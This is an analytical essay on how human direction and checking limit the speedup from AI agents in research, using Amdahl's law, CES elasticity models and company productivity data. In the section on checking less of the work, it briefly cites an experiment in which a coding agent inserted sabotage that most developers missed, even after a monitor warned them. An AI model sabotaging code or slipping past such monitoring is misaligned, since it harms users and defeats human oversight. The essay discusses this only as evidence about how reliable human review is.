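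These ratios compare agent hours with staff hours, so they don't measure fan-out. The study counts the hours of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its own task, so a researcher who directs one agent with ten helpers can appear to direct eleven. It also assumes that staff work 40 hours a week, whereas agents can run all night. A ratio of six means 240 agent hours a week, which one or two agents could supply by running around the clock. Even the researchers' 760 hours would take four or five.

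An agent was waiting for a person during about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), whose title quotes an employee. Another employee compared the agents to children who use the same tone whether they need a juice box opened or have cut a finger. In Olsen and Wood's terms, this adds to the effort of choosing which agent to help, because the person directing them has to look into each request to find out whether it matters.

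Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, lists the results by department. A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than twice the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent half of a 40-hour week reading would get through less than 5% of that output.

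Much of that output probably doesn't need a reader, so the 424-hour figure doesn't measure neglected work. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and checking whether an experiment supports its conclusion takes much longer than reading the write-up.

Employees responded by doing more *meta-work*, the study's term for writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting how to work with them. An automated classifier estimated from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein gives 29% for infrastructure, the highest share of any group, and lists examples such as performance reviews for agents and an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Standing written instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, according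 to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a blog post by a company that sells tools for managing agents.

The fan-out formula omits meta-work because meta-work belongs to no single task. Some of it should save at least as much time as it takes, since writing down a rule once can save someone from answering the same question fifty times. But written rules go out of date. Fortin recounts that one employee's name stayed on a months-old document about company merchandise, and agents kept asking that person for T-shirts and mugs long after the job had passed to someone else. Correcting the agents' outdated context took more human attention.

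Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more. The company's growth explains part of the increase, but more time in meetings leaves less time to answer agents.

Despite the waiting, engineers produced much more code. PyTorchKR reports that they were making 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers, before and after they started using agents, with 74 who had not, and found that the agent users added much more code. They also found no difference in how often anyone later deleted or reverted agent-written code and code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. But engineers chose when to start using agents, perhaps when they had a lot of suitable work, and more commits do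 not necessarily mean more research results. Anthropic was also studying its own product and published no raw data.

### Whether idle agents matter

Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. There is a good case that it doesn't. An agent waiting for an answer generates no text and so costs very little, while the person it is waiting for is expensive. When the researcher in the example went from four agents to eight, her agents spent much more of their time idle, but she got more done. With fifteen agents, each is idle 80% of the time, as at Anthropic, and she finishes as many tasks as she possibly could.

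So we would expect a high idle share if people sensibly open more sessions than they can keep up with. It could equally come from people leaving sessions open during lunch. Either way, it doesn't follow that Anthropic would get five times as much done if the agents never had to wait. An agent that works without anyone answering it is useful only if it makes the right choices by itself, and it may have stopped because it couldn't make them.

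The idle share suggests that more agents of the same kind, or faster ones, would add little for people who already have several waiting. This weakens Greenblatt's argument that agents' speed would make up for the trouble they cause a manager, because the extra speed shortens the part of the cycle that doesn't need her. His other suggestions, that she reject most of the work and make the agents do more to understand the project, would help more because they reduce the attention each task takes.

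Waiting can idle hardware and slow the research, even when the agent's time is free. If an experiment has reserved chips and can't continue until someone chooses a setting, the chips sit unused. If each experiment depends on the last result, a delay of nearly three hours at each step leaves time for only two or three steps in a working day. A person also has more to recall after three hours away from a task than after ten minutes. Long queues can therefore increase the interaction time that caused them.

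### Reading more slowly than agents write

Checking is the step most likely to take longer as agents improve, because they produce so much. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person concentrating reads 20 to 40. At those rates, ten minutes of an agent's writing takes 50 to 70 minutes to read. The formula then gives a fan-out of about 1.2, so a person who read every line could not keep even two agents busy.

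In machine learning research, though, an agent may change thirty lines of code and then wait six hours for a model to train. The gap between how fast agents write code and how fast a person can read it therefore limits engineering more than experiments. The hard part of checking an experiment is deciding whether the comparison was fair.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four sessions, and three was the most common number. None ordinarily ran more than eight, although one described handing small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. If three is roughly the number they could keep busy, the formula implies that each agent ran alone for about twice as long as it took to direct. Most had started using several agents to fill the time they spent waiting for one. One said that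 when he ran five or six at a time, he was nearly always answering questions or redirecting agents, and it felt like coding full-time again. Others didn't notice when an agent stalled, or lost track of what each session was doing.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that helps developers plan which tasks depend on each other, logs what each agent does, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their peak. They also said they switched less and spent less effort keeping track. This is good evidence that better tools can reduce interaction time, at least over short tasks.

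However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that were going wrong. The tool made it easier to see which agent needed help and to remember what it was doing, but no easier to judge its work, which is the step that depends most on project context.

### Checking less of the work

One objection is that a person directing agents doesn't have to read everything they produce, just as a manager doesn't read every line her staff write. The person could instead check a sample, run automated tests, or have other agents summarise the results.

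Checking only a sample of results saves the most attention for the least effort. Suppose the researcher in the six-hour example spends 75 of her 90 minutes on close checking. If she checks only one result in five, average interaction time drops to 30 minutes and fan-out rises from 5 to 13. But if ten results in every hundred contain an error that only she would spot, she now catches two and misses eight. That may be acceptable when the results are separate bug fixes. In research, though, later experiments build on earlier ones, so a single false result like the 8% saving can undermine many of them. She could instead check the results that would lead to decisions committing a lot of resources, which is surely better than choosing at random, but she has to know enough about each result to identify them.

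Automated checks don't get tired, and they can cover every result. They work best where someone can define success in advance, as with the software for which Redwood Research estimated such long time horizons. They miss anything that nobody thought to test. The invented project's scores from before March came from a faulty script, so an automatic comparison with those scores would have approved bad results all spring. Anthropic's finding about deleted code has a similar gap, because nobody would have a reason to delete a well-written program that ran the wrong experiment.

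Someone also has to act on what the checks find. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the alerts. Deliberate sabotage is an extreme case, but people already answering too many requests will probably respond no better to warnings about ordinary mistakes.

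The most direct way to handle the volume of text is to have agents summarise the work of other agents. A person can direct one agent that directs ten others and reports back, which the formula would treat as a single agent with a long running time. The difficulty is deciding what the report should leave out. An agent without project context might reasonably not mention that eleven of forty runs had no recorded settings, or might drop those runs and report only the other twenty-nine. The researcher would never learn that there had been a question about what to do with the eleven. An agent could pick out the details that matter to her only if it already had much of the context she is there to supply.

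*The Observability Gap* (2026) tested an extreme version of this arrangement. A coding agent built 3D scenes, and the people giving it feedback saw only the pictures, which kept their workload small. They could tell when a scene was wrong, but their comments never got the agent to produce a fully correct one, even though it could rediscover the main functions it needed. The agent began to make progress again once the experimenters supplied a little knowledge about the code. Long and colleagues recommend a compromise in which developers work from an overview but can quickly get back to the underlying evidence. This saves less attention the more often a developer has to go back to the evidence, and she needs to know the project well enough to recognise when she should.

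## The limit on speedup when part of the work stays human

People who direct agents still do part of the work themselves, and that part limits how much faster a project can go, however many agents they run. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that computer programs face the same kind of limit. Adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the other parts eventually take up nearly all of the running time.

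### Amdahl's law

*Amdahl's law* puts this limit into a formula. Applied to agents, it needs two quantities. The *human share*, h, is the fraction of a project's original working time that people must still spend after delegating everything they can. The agents' speed, s, is how many times faster they get through the delegated work than people did. If the project originally took one unit of time, the human part still takes h. The delegated part used to take 1 − h and now takes (1 − h)/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

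speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As agents get faster, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/h.

If a project takes 100 working days and humans do 20% of the work, agents that are ten times as fast finish the other 80 days' work in 8. The project then takes 28 days, a speedup of 3.6. Infinitely fast agents would still leave 20 days of human work, so the speedup cannot exceed 5. With a human share of 5%, agents that are ten times as fast cut the project to 14.5 days, a speedup of 6.9, and the limit rises to 20.

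| Human share | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If 20% of the work stays human and agents do the rest ten times faster, the overall speedup is 3.6. Making the agents another ten times faster raises the speedup only to 4.8, whereas cutting the human share to 5% instead would nearly double it from 3.6.

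The human share includes the time people spend directing agents. Suppose nobody can delegate 10% of a project, and directing the other 90% takes a tenth of the time that work originally took. Directing then adds 9%, so the human share is 19% and the limit on speedup is 5.3 rather than 10. Halving the time spent directing would raise the limit to 6.9, and so would halving the part that nobody can delegate. Even if people could delegate everything, directing would still take a tenth of the original time and limit the speedup to 10.

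The formula adds the agents' time to the human time, which assumes the researcher does nothing while agents run. In practice she can work on something else. If she always has another agent to brief or another result to check, as in the queueing example with eight or more agents, only her own time limits the pace, and the speedup is already near its limit of 1/h.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* similarly applies Amdahl's law to agents. In one of its simulations, a person spends one unit of effort briefing the agent on each decision it can't infer and 0.05 units checking every decision. If the agent infers 90% of the decisions, human effort averages 0.15 units per decision. At 99%, it averages 0.06, of which 0.05 is checking. These inputs are assumed, not measured, but the simulation shows why giving agents more context would eventually stop helping unless checking also took less effort.

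Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a case of Amdahl's law inside the company, where code review became a new bottleneck as employees merged more code. It also considers a future in which people spend most of their time setting direction, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 9%, the maximum speedup would be about 11 times. This limit assumes that directing agents takes no other human time, which the code review bottleneck contradicts.

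Nobody outside the companies knows what the human share is. The closest published figure comes from an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which measures how far AI has taken over the company's AI research and development. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and it did none of the work with full autonomy.

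The human share depends on how many hours people still put in, but the index records only who leads the work. The remaining 74% therefore can't be used as the human share to derive a limit of about 1.4. AI also collaborated on most of that 74% and presumably made some of it faster, while supervising the other 26% still takes human time.

### Newman's bet against *AI 2027*

In January 2025, Newman told Greenblatt that a tenfold gain would require automating at least 90% of researchers' work, which is Amdahl's law with a human share of 10%. He expanded the argument later that year in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. It criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years.

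The forecasters estimated how long each step would take people working without AI help or growth in computing power. Newman added up their median estimates and found that getting from an AI that outperforms the best human coders to superintelligence would take well over a century. The scenario fits this into a few years by assuming that AI multiplies the pace of research. The multiplier is 5 once AI is a superhuman coder, 25 once it is a superhuman researcher, 250 once it is vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 at superintelligence.

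Under Amdahl's law, people can do very little of the work at those speeds. A speedup of 25 allows a human share of at most 4%, or about an hour and a half of the original 40-hour week. At 250 it allows less than ten minutes, and at 2,000 just over a minute. Newman thought such small shares implausible because AI research involves many kinds of work, including cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and evaluating safety, and some would surely be harder to automate than others.

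The forecasters had anticipated this objection. They imagined an AI that was superb at choosing experiments but could not help carry them out. Even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time, they argued, much better choices could more than double the rate of progress. Newman replied that progress is not simply the product of two such factors. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them. Short-horizon agents fit his order better than the forecasters', since these agents speed up the execution of experiments but leave most of the choosing to people.

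In the comments, Greenblatt argued that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher, as the scenario uses the term, can replace the best human researchers at any task that would otherwise hold up the work, so no human part is left to slow it down. Scarce computing power might still slow the work, but that would need a separate argument. One of the forecasters agreed with Greenblatt.

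Another commenter suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI. If human research is slow because people are bad at one critical part of it, an AI that was good at that part could remove the delay. Newman answered with an example of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI gave no real help with ten of them, those ten would make up at least 1% of the work and limit the speedup to at most 100 times. Greenblatt replied that an AI that matched people at the ten activities, but ran 30 times as fast, would raise the limit to 3,000 times. Newman responded that speed doesn't help when the output is unusable. Many fast agents that chose experiments badly might achieve little, and people would still have to choose the experiments.

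In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman dropped the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He instead questioned how long the milestones would take to reach and whether such speedups were possible with a fairly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts. He still found the larger multipliers hard to believe, but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

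A commenter asked Newman to imagine an AI company with the same chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all of average ability and working a hundred times more slowly than normal. That company would surely make much slower progress, the commenter argued, so faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. Newman found the comparison helpful but still suspected that parts of the research process fell outside thinking, coding and analysing data.

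Newman was right to concede the point about AI that can do everything, but his original objection still applies to short-horizon agents, because they leave part of every project to a person who carries its context. This assumes that people have to keep doing each kind of work in the same proportions.

### When the mix of work can change

A research team can change what work it does, whereas a program that runs on more processors still has to do the same calculations. If code becomes easier to produce, the team can write more of it and try to manage with less of something else. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a related idea from computing, Gustafson's law, which says that people with faster machines tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer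 in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the company gained the fixes but didn't save four years of anyone's time.

How much a team gains by changing the mix depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At zero, the two kinds of work have to come in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At very high values they are interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. If the time needed for a given amount of one kind of work falls by 1% relative to the other, people who use their time well will do 0.5% more of it relative to the other when the elasticity is 0.5, and 2% more when it is 2.

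For example, many small experiments can sometimes replace one well-chosen experiment. Suppose the researcher in the invented project has twenty possible explanations for why training goes wrong. She could spend two days with the logs and her memory of past runs and then test the most likely one, or she could have agents test all twenty overnight. If the tests take little compute and give clear answers, they replace two days of her thinking, and the elasticity is high.

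But the fault appears only in middle-sized models, so twenty tests might need more chips than she has. If each test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, twenty tests will produce about one on average, and somebody has to recognise it. If the true explanation isn't on the list, running more of the same tests won't find it. The elasticity is low in those circumstances.

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With elasticity σ (sigma), it gives

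speedup = [h + (1 − h) × s^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. It is undefined at σ = 1, but the speedup approaches s^(1 − h) as σ approaches 1. The table shows the speedup for a human share of 20%, assuming people move their time to where it helps most.

| Elasticity | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
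| 0.5 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 62 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 39.8 | none |

The elasticity changes the speedup by less than a factor of two when agents are ten times as fast, but by more than a factor of eight when they are a hundred times as fast. So people who disagree completely about the long-run limit could still expect similar speedups from the agents of the next year or two.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same limit for elasticities below 1. With unlimited AI labour, research can go at most h^(−1/(1 − σ)) times as fast as with people alone. An elasticity of 0.5 therefore squares the limit in Amdahl's law, so a human share of 5% allows a speedup of 400 instead of 20. These limits cover thinking and coding but not the chips that experiments need.

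Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity is 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, a human share of 20% would allow a speedup of about 13,000, so the limit depends almost entirely on the elasticity. But the central value comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, and published estimates of substitution between computing power and labour in research range from none to easy.

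Very high values also have strange consequences. Tadepalli points out that if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Greenblatt's example, in which researchers all move to the faster of two equally good lines of work, also assumes nearly perfect substitution, but between whole lines of work, where that assumption is more plausible.

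### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this might imply about researcher uplift. The conclusions were his own, and some of his colleagues disagreed with them.

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median view among people he asked. He also assumes, pessimistically, that AI speeds up only the coding.

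With an elasticity of 1, research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of everything else. Researchers who use their time well then spend half of it on each, however fast coding becomes. If coding becomes eight times faster, they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

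Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8 for the same case, with a human share of 50% and coding eight times as fast. Under the law, each piece of research needs the same amount of code as before, so researchers who got 1.8 times as much done would write only 1.8 times as much code.

This is why an elasticity of zero could never have produced Anthropic's figure. If coding took half of researchers' time and became instantaneous, they could spend twice as much time on everything else and complete twice as much research. They would need only twice as much code, and any more would be useless. They could use eight times as much code only if coding had originally taken seven-eighths of their time. If it took half, three-quarters of the code they now merge must serve no purpose.

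Kwa then worked out what an eightfold rise would mean at other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Implied speedup in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift depends surprisingly little on the elasticity. If the elasticity is low, extra code isn't worth much, so people would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If the elasticity is high, extra code is valuable and people spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise. These effects nearly cancel out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and Anthropic's eightfold figure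 happens to be close to that.

The other columns change a lot. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. For a company whose researchers once spent half their time coding, the limit on uplift from faster coding alone would then be at least 4, rather than 2.

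AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, so Kwa also tried a version that separates them. In one case, half the original coding time went to low-stakes code, which AI made about 23 times as fast to write, while high-stakes code became only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift in that case was about 2.5, and it ranged from 2.3 to 2.7 across the cases he found plausible. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. These estimates are for researcher uplift, and the overall speedup would be smaller.

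### Whether the extra code is worth anything

Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's main worry is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who could be compared wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83, the real increase at Anthropic would be about 4.4 times, and the version of the model with two kinds of code would give an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

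Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. He had heard that newer models were not much wordier than older ones.

People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one quick check. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of that code would have very little value. The CES formula partly accounts for this, since extra code adds less and less value at low elasticities, but more of the code may be nearly useless than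 the formula predicts.

Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. But they might write more code because it has become fun, or because of company policy. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, but colleagues may still notice how many lines someone writes, since they are so easy to count.

Kwa assumes that people use their time well and concludes that the extra code must be valuable. One commenter pointed out that someone who doubts that code can replace other work so easily could instead conclude that people are using their time badly. The same commenter thought most of the new code probably went into products such as Claude Code, which win customers but don't directly advance research. Another commenter, who uses agents to build software, said that ideas had become the bottleneck. His team could test more of them,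 but good ones turned up about as often as before.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but that one measure couldn't justify much confidence. He argued that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half the code has very little value, the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest calculation would then give an uplift of 1.6. The lower estimate also weakens the case against a strict limit. If coding still takes at least 17% of researchers' time, an increase of 2.5 times is compatible with an elasticity as low as 0.2, which would limit uplift from faster coding to about 2.4 instead of 4.

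Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems fair for engineering-heavy work, but the estimate depends on how many of the lines of code matter, which Anthropic could measure but outsiders can't. The case against an elasticity of exactly zero is stronger, because it fails only if researchers waste most of their code or used to spend far more than half their time coding.

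### Whether context is like other non-coding work

Kwa's "everything else" includes non-coding work whether or not it needs project context. An agent with a modest brief can draw charts, summarise papers and write routine updates. But deciding whether to believe the 8% saving required someone who remembered what happened in February. An average elasticity for all of this work could hide a part that nothing can replace.

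Kwa's method can be used to estimate how much the need for project context could limit the speedup from AI. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent 50% of their time on code, 30% on other work that code can partly replace, and 20% on work that needs project context. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between the first two is 1, as in Kwa's simplest case, and that nothing can replace the context work, so every piece of research needs a fixed amount of it. Research could then never become more than 5 times faster, however fast coding becomes.

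These researchers could still have written eight times as much code. Coding would be about 15 times as fast per hour and would still take 26% of their time. Their uplift would be about 2.9, almost the same as in Kwa's calculation without a limit. So Anthropic's figure is good evidence that non-coding work as a whole doesn't impose a strict limit of 2, but it can't rule out a strict limit of 5 from context.

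With the strict limit, context work would now take 58% of researchers' time, up from 20%. If code could replace it as easily as other work, it would still take 20%. Meta-work and meetings have grown at Anthropic, as we would expect if context were becoming the bottleneck, but neither measure shows how much time researchers spend on decisions that need context.

There are good reasons to doubt that the elasticity for context is zero. Redoing work can sometimes replace remembering it, as when a careful newcomer tunes the older method without knowing what happened in February. Code that takes little effort to write can also record the settings of every run, so nobody has to remember which runs a colleague started by hand.

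These substitutes work only when somebody knows what to check or record. Rerunning an experiment can't show what standard the team has agreed to hold results to, or what the researcher's manager will pay for. Rerunning is also expensive when the forgotten result came from a run on the company's largest model. Facts about model behavior that a small experiment can recheck are probably much easier to replace than context about people's decisions.

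A company can also choose projects that need less context. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The task needs little project history, and its goal and correctness checks are fixed in advance. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, sped the code up about 52 times on average, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to speed it up 4 times. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from steady, incremental work rather than rare breakthroughs. If so, moving people and chips to projects like this one could raise output even if human context remained irreplaceable everywhere else. The gain would shrink as the company used up the best such projects.

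Anthropic also tested models' judgement within research sessions. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a model given the record of a session can sometimes replace a person's judgement, especially when that judgement was poor. The test did not cover choices between projects.

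## Whether longer agent tasks need less human direction

Once agents are fast, a project speeds up mainly when it needs less human time, and the obvious way to reduce that time is to give agents longer tasks. An agent that can work for a week from one brief needs fewer briefs than one that can work for an afternoon, even if both forget everything when they finish. The amount of human attention saved depends on how much more direction each longer task needs.

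### A project of 1,000 hours

The numbers in this example are invented. A project would take an expert 1,000 hours, and she can delegate all of it. She spends half an hour directing each task she delegates, however long the task is. She has enough other work that she never sits waiting for an agent.

If agents can handle 4-hour tasks, the project splits into 250 tasks and takes 125 hours of her time, a speedup of 8. If they can handle 40-hour tasks, with no more memory than before, it splits into 25 tasks and takes 12.5 hours of her time, a speedup of 80.

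Suppose a further 5% of the original hours goes into decisions that only she can make as context carrier, such as whether to believe a surprising result. These decisions are scattered through the tasks, so the number of tasks stays the same, but she spends 50 more hours. With 4-hour tasks she spends 175 hours and the speedup is 5.7. With 40-hour tasks she spends 62.5 hours and the speedup is 16. The speedup stays below 20 at any task length, because the 50 hours remain even if one agent does the whole project as a single task.

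It is also doubtful that longer tasks would need only half an hour of direction, since a week's work usually takes longer to explain and check than an afternoon's. The table compares the two cases above with two others in which a 4-hour task still takes half an hour of direction but longer tasks take more.

| Task length | Half an hour per task | Half an hour per task, plus 50 hours of context decisions | Direction grows with the square root of task length | Direction grows in proportion to task length |
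|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 5.7 | 8 | 8 |
| 40 hours | 80 | 16 | 25 | 8 |
| 200 hours | 400 | 19 | 57 | 8 |

If direction grows in proportion, a 40-hour task takes five hours to direct and longer tasks save her nothing.

### Why direction might grow with the task

*The Novelty Bottleneck*, which appeared in March 2026, argues for the last column. It treats a task as a long list of small decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably infer what the person wants. Human effort has four parts: specifying the novel decisions, checking the output, correcting mistakes, and splitting the work into pieces that an agent can handle. The model rests on five assumptions:

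- Decisions are roughly independent, so settling one does not settle others.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the fraction of novel ones is constant.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
- The person already knows what she wants.
- The agent does not learn during a task.

Under these assumptions, a task with twice as many decisions has twice as many to specify, check and correct. The paper calls this result "essentially bookkeeping" because it follows almost directly from the assumptions. Its less obvious claim is that human effort cannot grow at an intermediate rate, as in the square-root column. Effort grows in proportion to the size of the task unless all four kinds of effort per decision fall to zero, in which case it stays the same however large the task is. The paper calls this its sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

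In the argument about corrections, each decision pushes the agent slightly off course in a random direction. Some of these slips cancel out, so the drift grows with the square root of the number of decisions. If a typical slip is 0.1 and the person can tolerate a drift of 1, she has to step in about every 100 decisions, or 10 times in a task of 1,000 decisions and 100 times in a task of 10,000.

A more accurate agent can go longer between interventions. Halving its typical slip lets it make 400 decisions instead of 100. In this model, giving the same agent a longer task saves no human attention, but switching to a better agent that can handle longer tasks does. In one of the paper's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and the unit of effort is the work of specifying one of them. Human effort falls from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36 when the agent becomes more accurate and catches most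 of its own mistakes. Specifying the novel decisions takes 0.30 of that 0.36, and greater accuracy can't reduce that part.

In this model, the human share can therefore fall year after year as agents improve, but it cannot reach zero while some decisions are still novel. Those decisions correspond to the 50 hours in the example.

The paper is too pessimistic in concluding that checks become rarer only slowly as agents improve. It uses an observation from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each additional "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9% per step, takes about the same engineering effort. A person who wants at least an 80% chance of no error between checks can leave a 99% reliable agent alone for 22 steps and a 99.9% reliable one for 223. By the paper's own formula, each additional nine makes checks about ten times rarer.

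### Elapsed time and the size of teams

According to the paper, sharing the work of directing agents among several people shortens a project without reducing the total human effort. Elapsed time can grow with only the square root of the project's size, while total human hours still grow in proportion to the size.

Total human time can grow faster than elapsed time as a project gets larger. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of direction, which a team splits evenly, and each member adds an hour of coordination to everyone's load. The fastest team has ten people, who each spend 10 hours directing and 10 coordinating, so they finish in 20 hours. If the project needs 400 hours of direction, the fastest team has 20 people and takes 40 hours. The elapsed time doubles, but total human time rises from 200 hours to 800.

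The paper also concludes that better agents make the best team smaller. If agents improve so much that the first project needs only 25 hours of direction, five people can finish it in 10 hours. A sixth would add more coordination time for the others than she saved them in directing. Where much of the project context is unwritten, coordination takes longer, since people have to explain the project to each other before they can share it. This makes the best team even smaller. In the extreme, it is one context carrier with her agents.

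### Which assumption to attack

The first assumption to question is that agents don't learn during a task. The paper itself identifies this as the most likely reason its conclusion could be wrong. It matters especially for short-horizon agents, which keep what they learn until the task ends. Patel noticed such learning when a model's suggestions became useful after four paragraphs of correction.

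Suppose an agent is certain to need a person's help with its first decision, has a one in two chance of needing it with the second, a one in three chance with the third, and so on. Over a task of 1,000 decisions, it will ask 7.5 questions on average. If the person splits the same work into ten tasks of 100 decisions, each new agent has to start learning again, and the average total rises to 52. Longer tasks would then save a lot of direction even though nothing carries over between them. METR's contractors seemed to need a roughly fixed 80 extra minutes to learn an unfamiliar codebase, which fits this pattern better than new questions arising at a constant rate.

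How well agents learn within a long task is less certain. Software has to condense an agent's record of its own work more often as a task gets longer, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied seem to have lost track of rules as a result.

One could also dispute the assumption that decisions are independent. In the invented project, a single instruction to ignore every score from before March would settle hundreds of later choices. The paper replies, with little support, that broad instructions can reduce human effort by a large constant factor but that the effort still grows almost in proportion to the task's length.

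Neither objection removes the need for checking. If the person spends 0.05 units checking each decision, 1,000 decisions take 50 units, far more than answering 7.5 questions. The paper accepts that tests and formal proofs can cut checking to a fixed amount where a machine can recognise success. It may also overstate the checking that experiments need, because a long comparison can end in a single number. Someone with enough project context can judge that number quickly, however many hours the agent spent producing it.

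Long tasks work less well when the person does not already know what she wants. In exploratory research, people often find this out by looking at early results. An agent on a 40-hour task might spend 36 hours on an approach that she would have abandoned after four. She would have saved several briefings but lost most of the agent's work and the chip time it used.

### Task length inside OpenAI

The most direct evidence on longer tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), in which the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

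Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI published a follow-up in November, by which time daily agent runtime averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours a day, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock.

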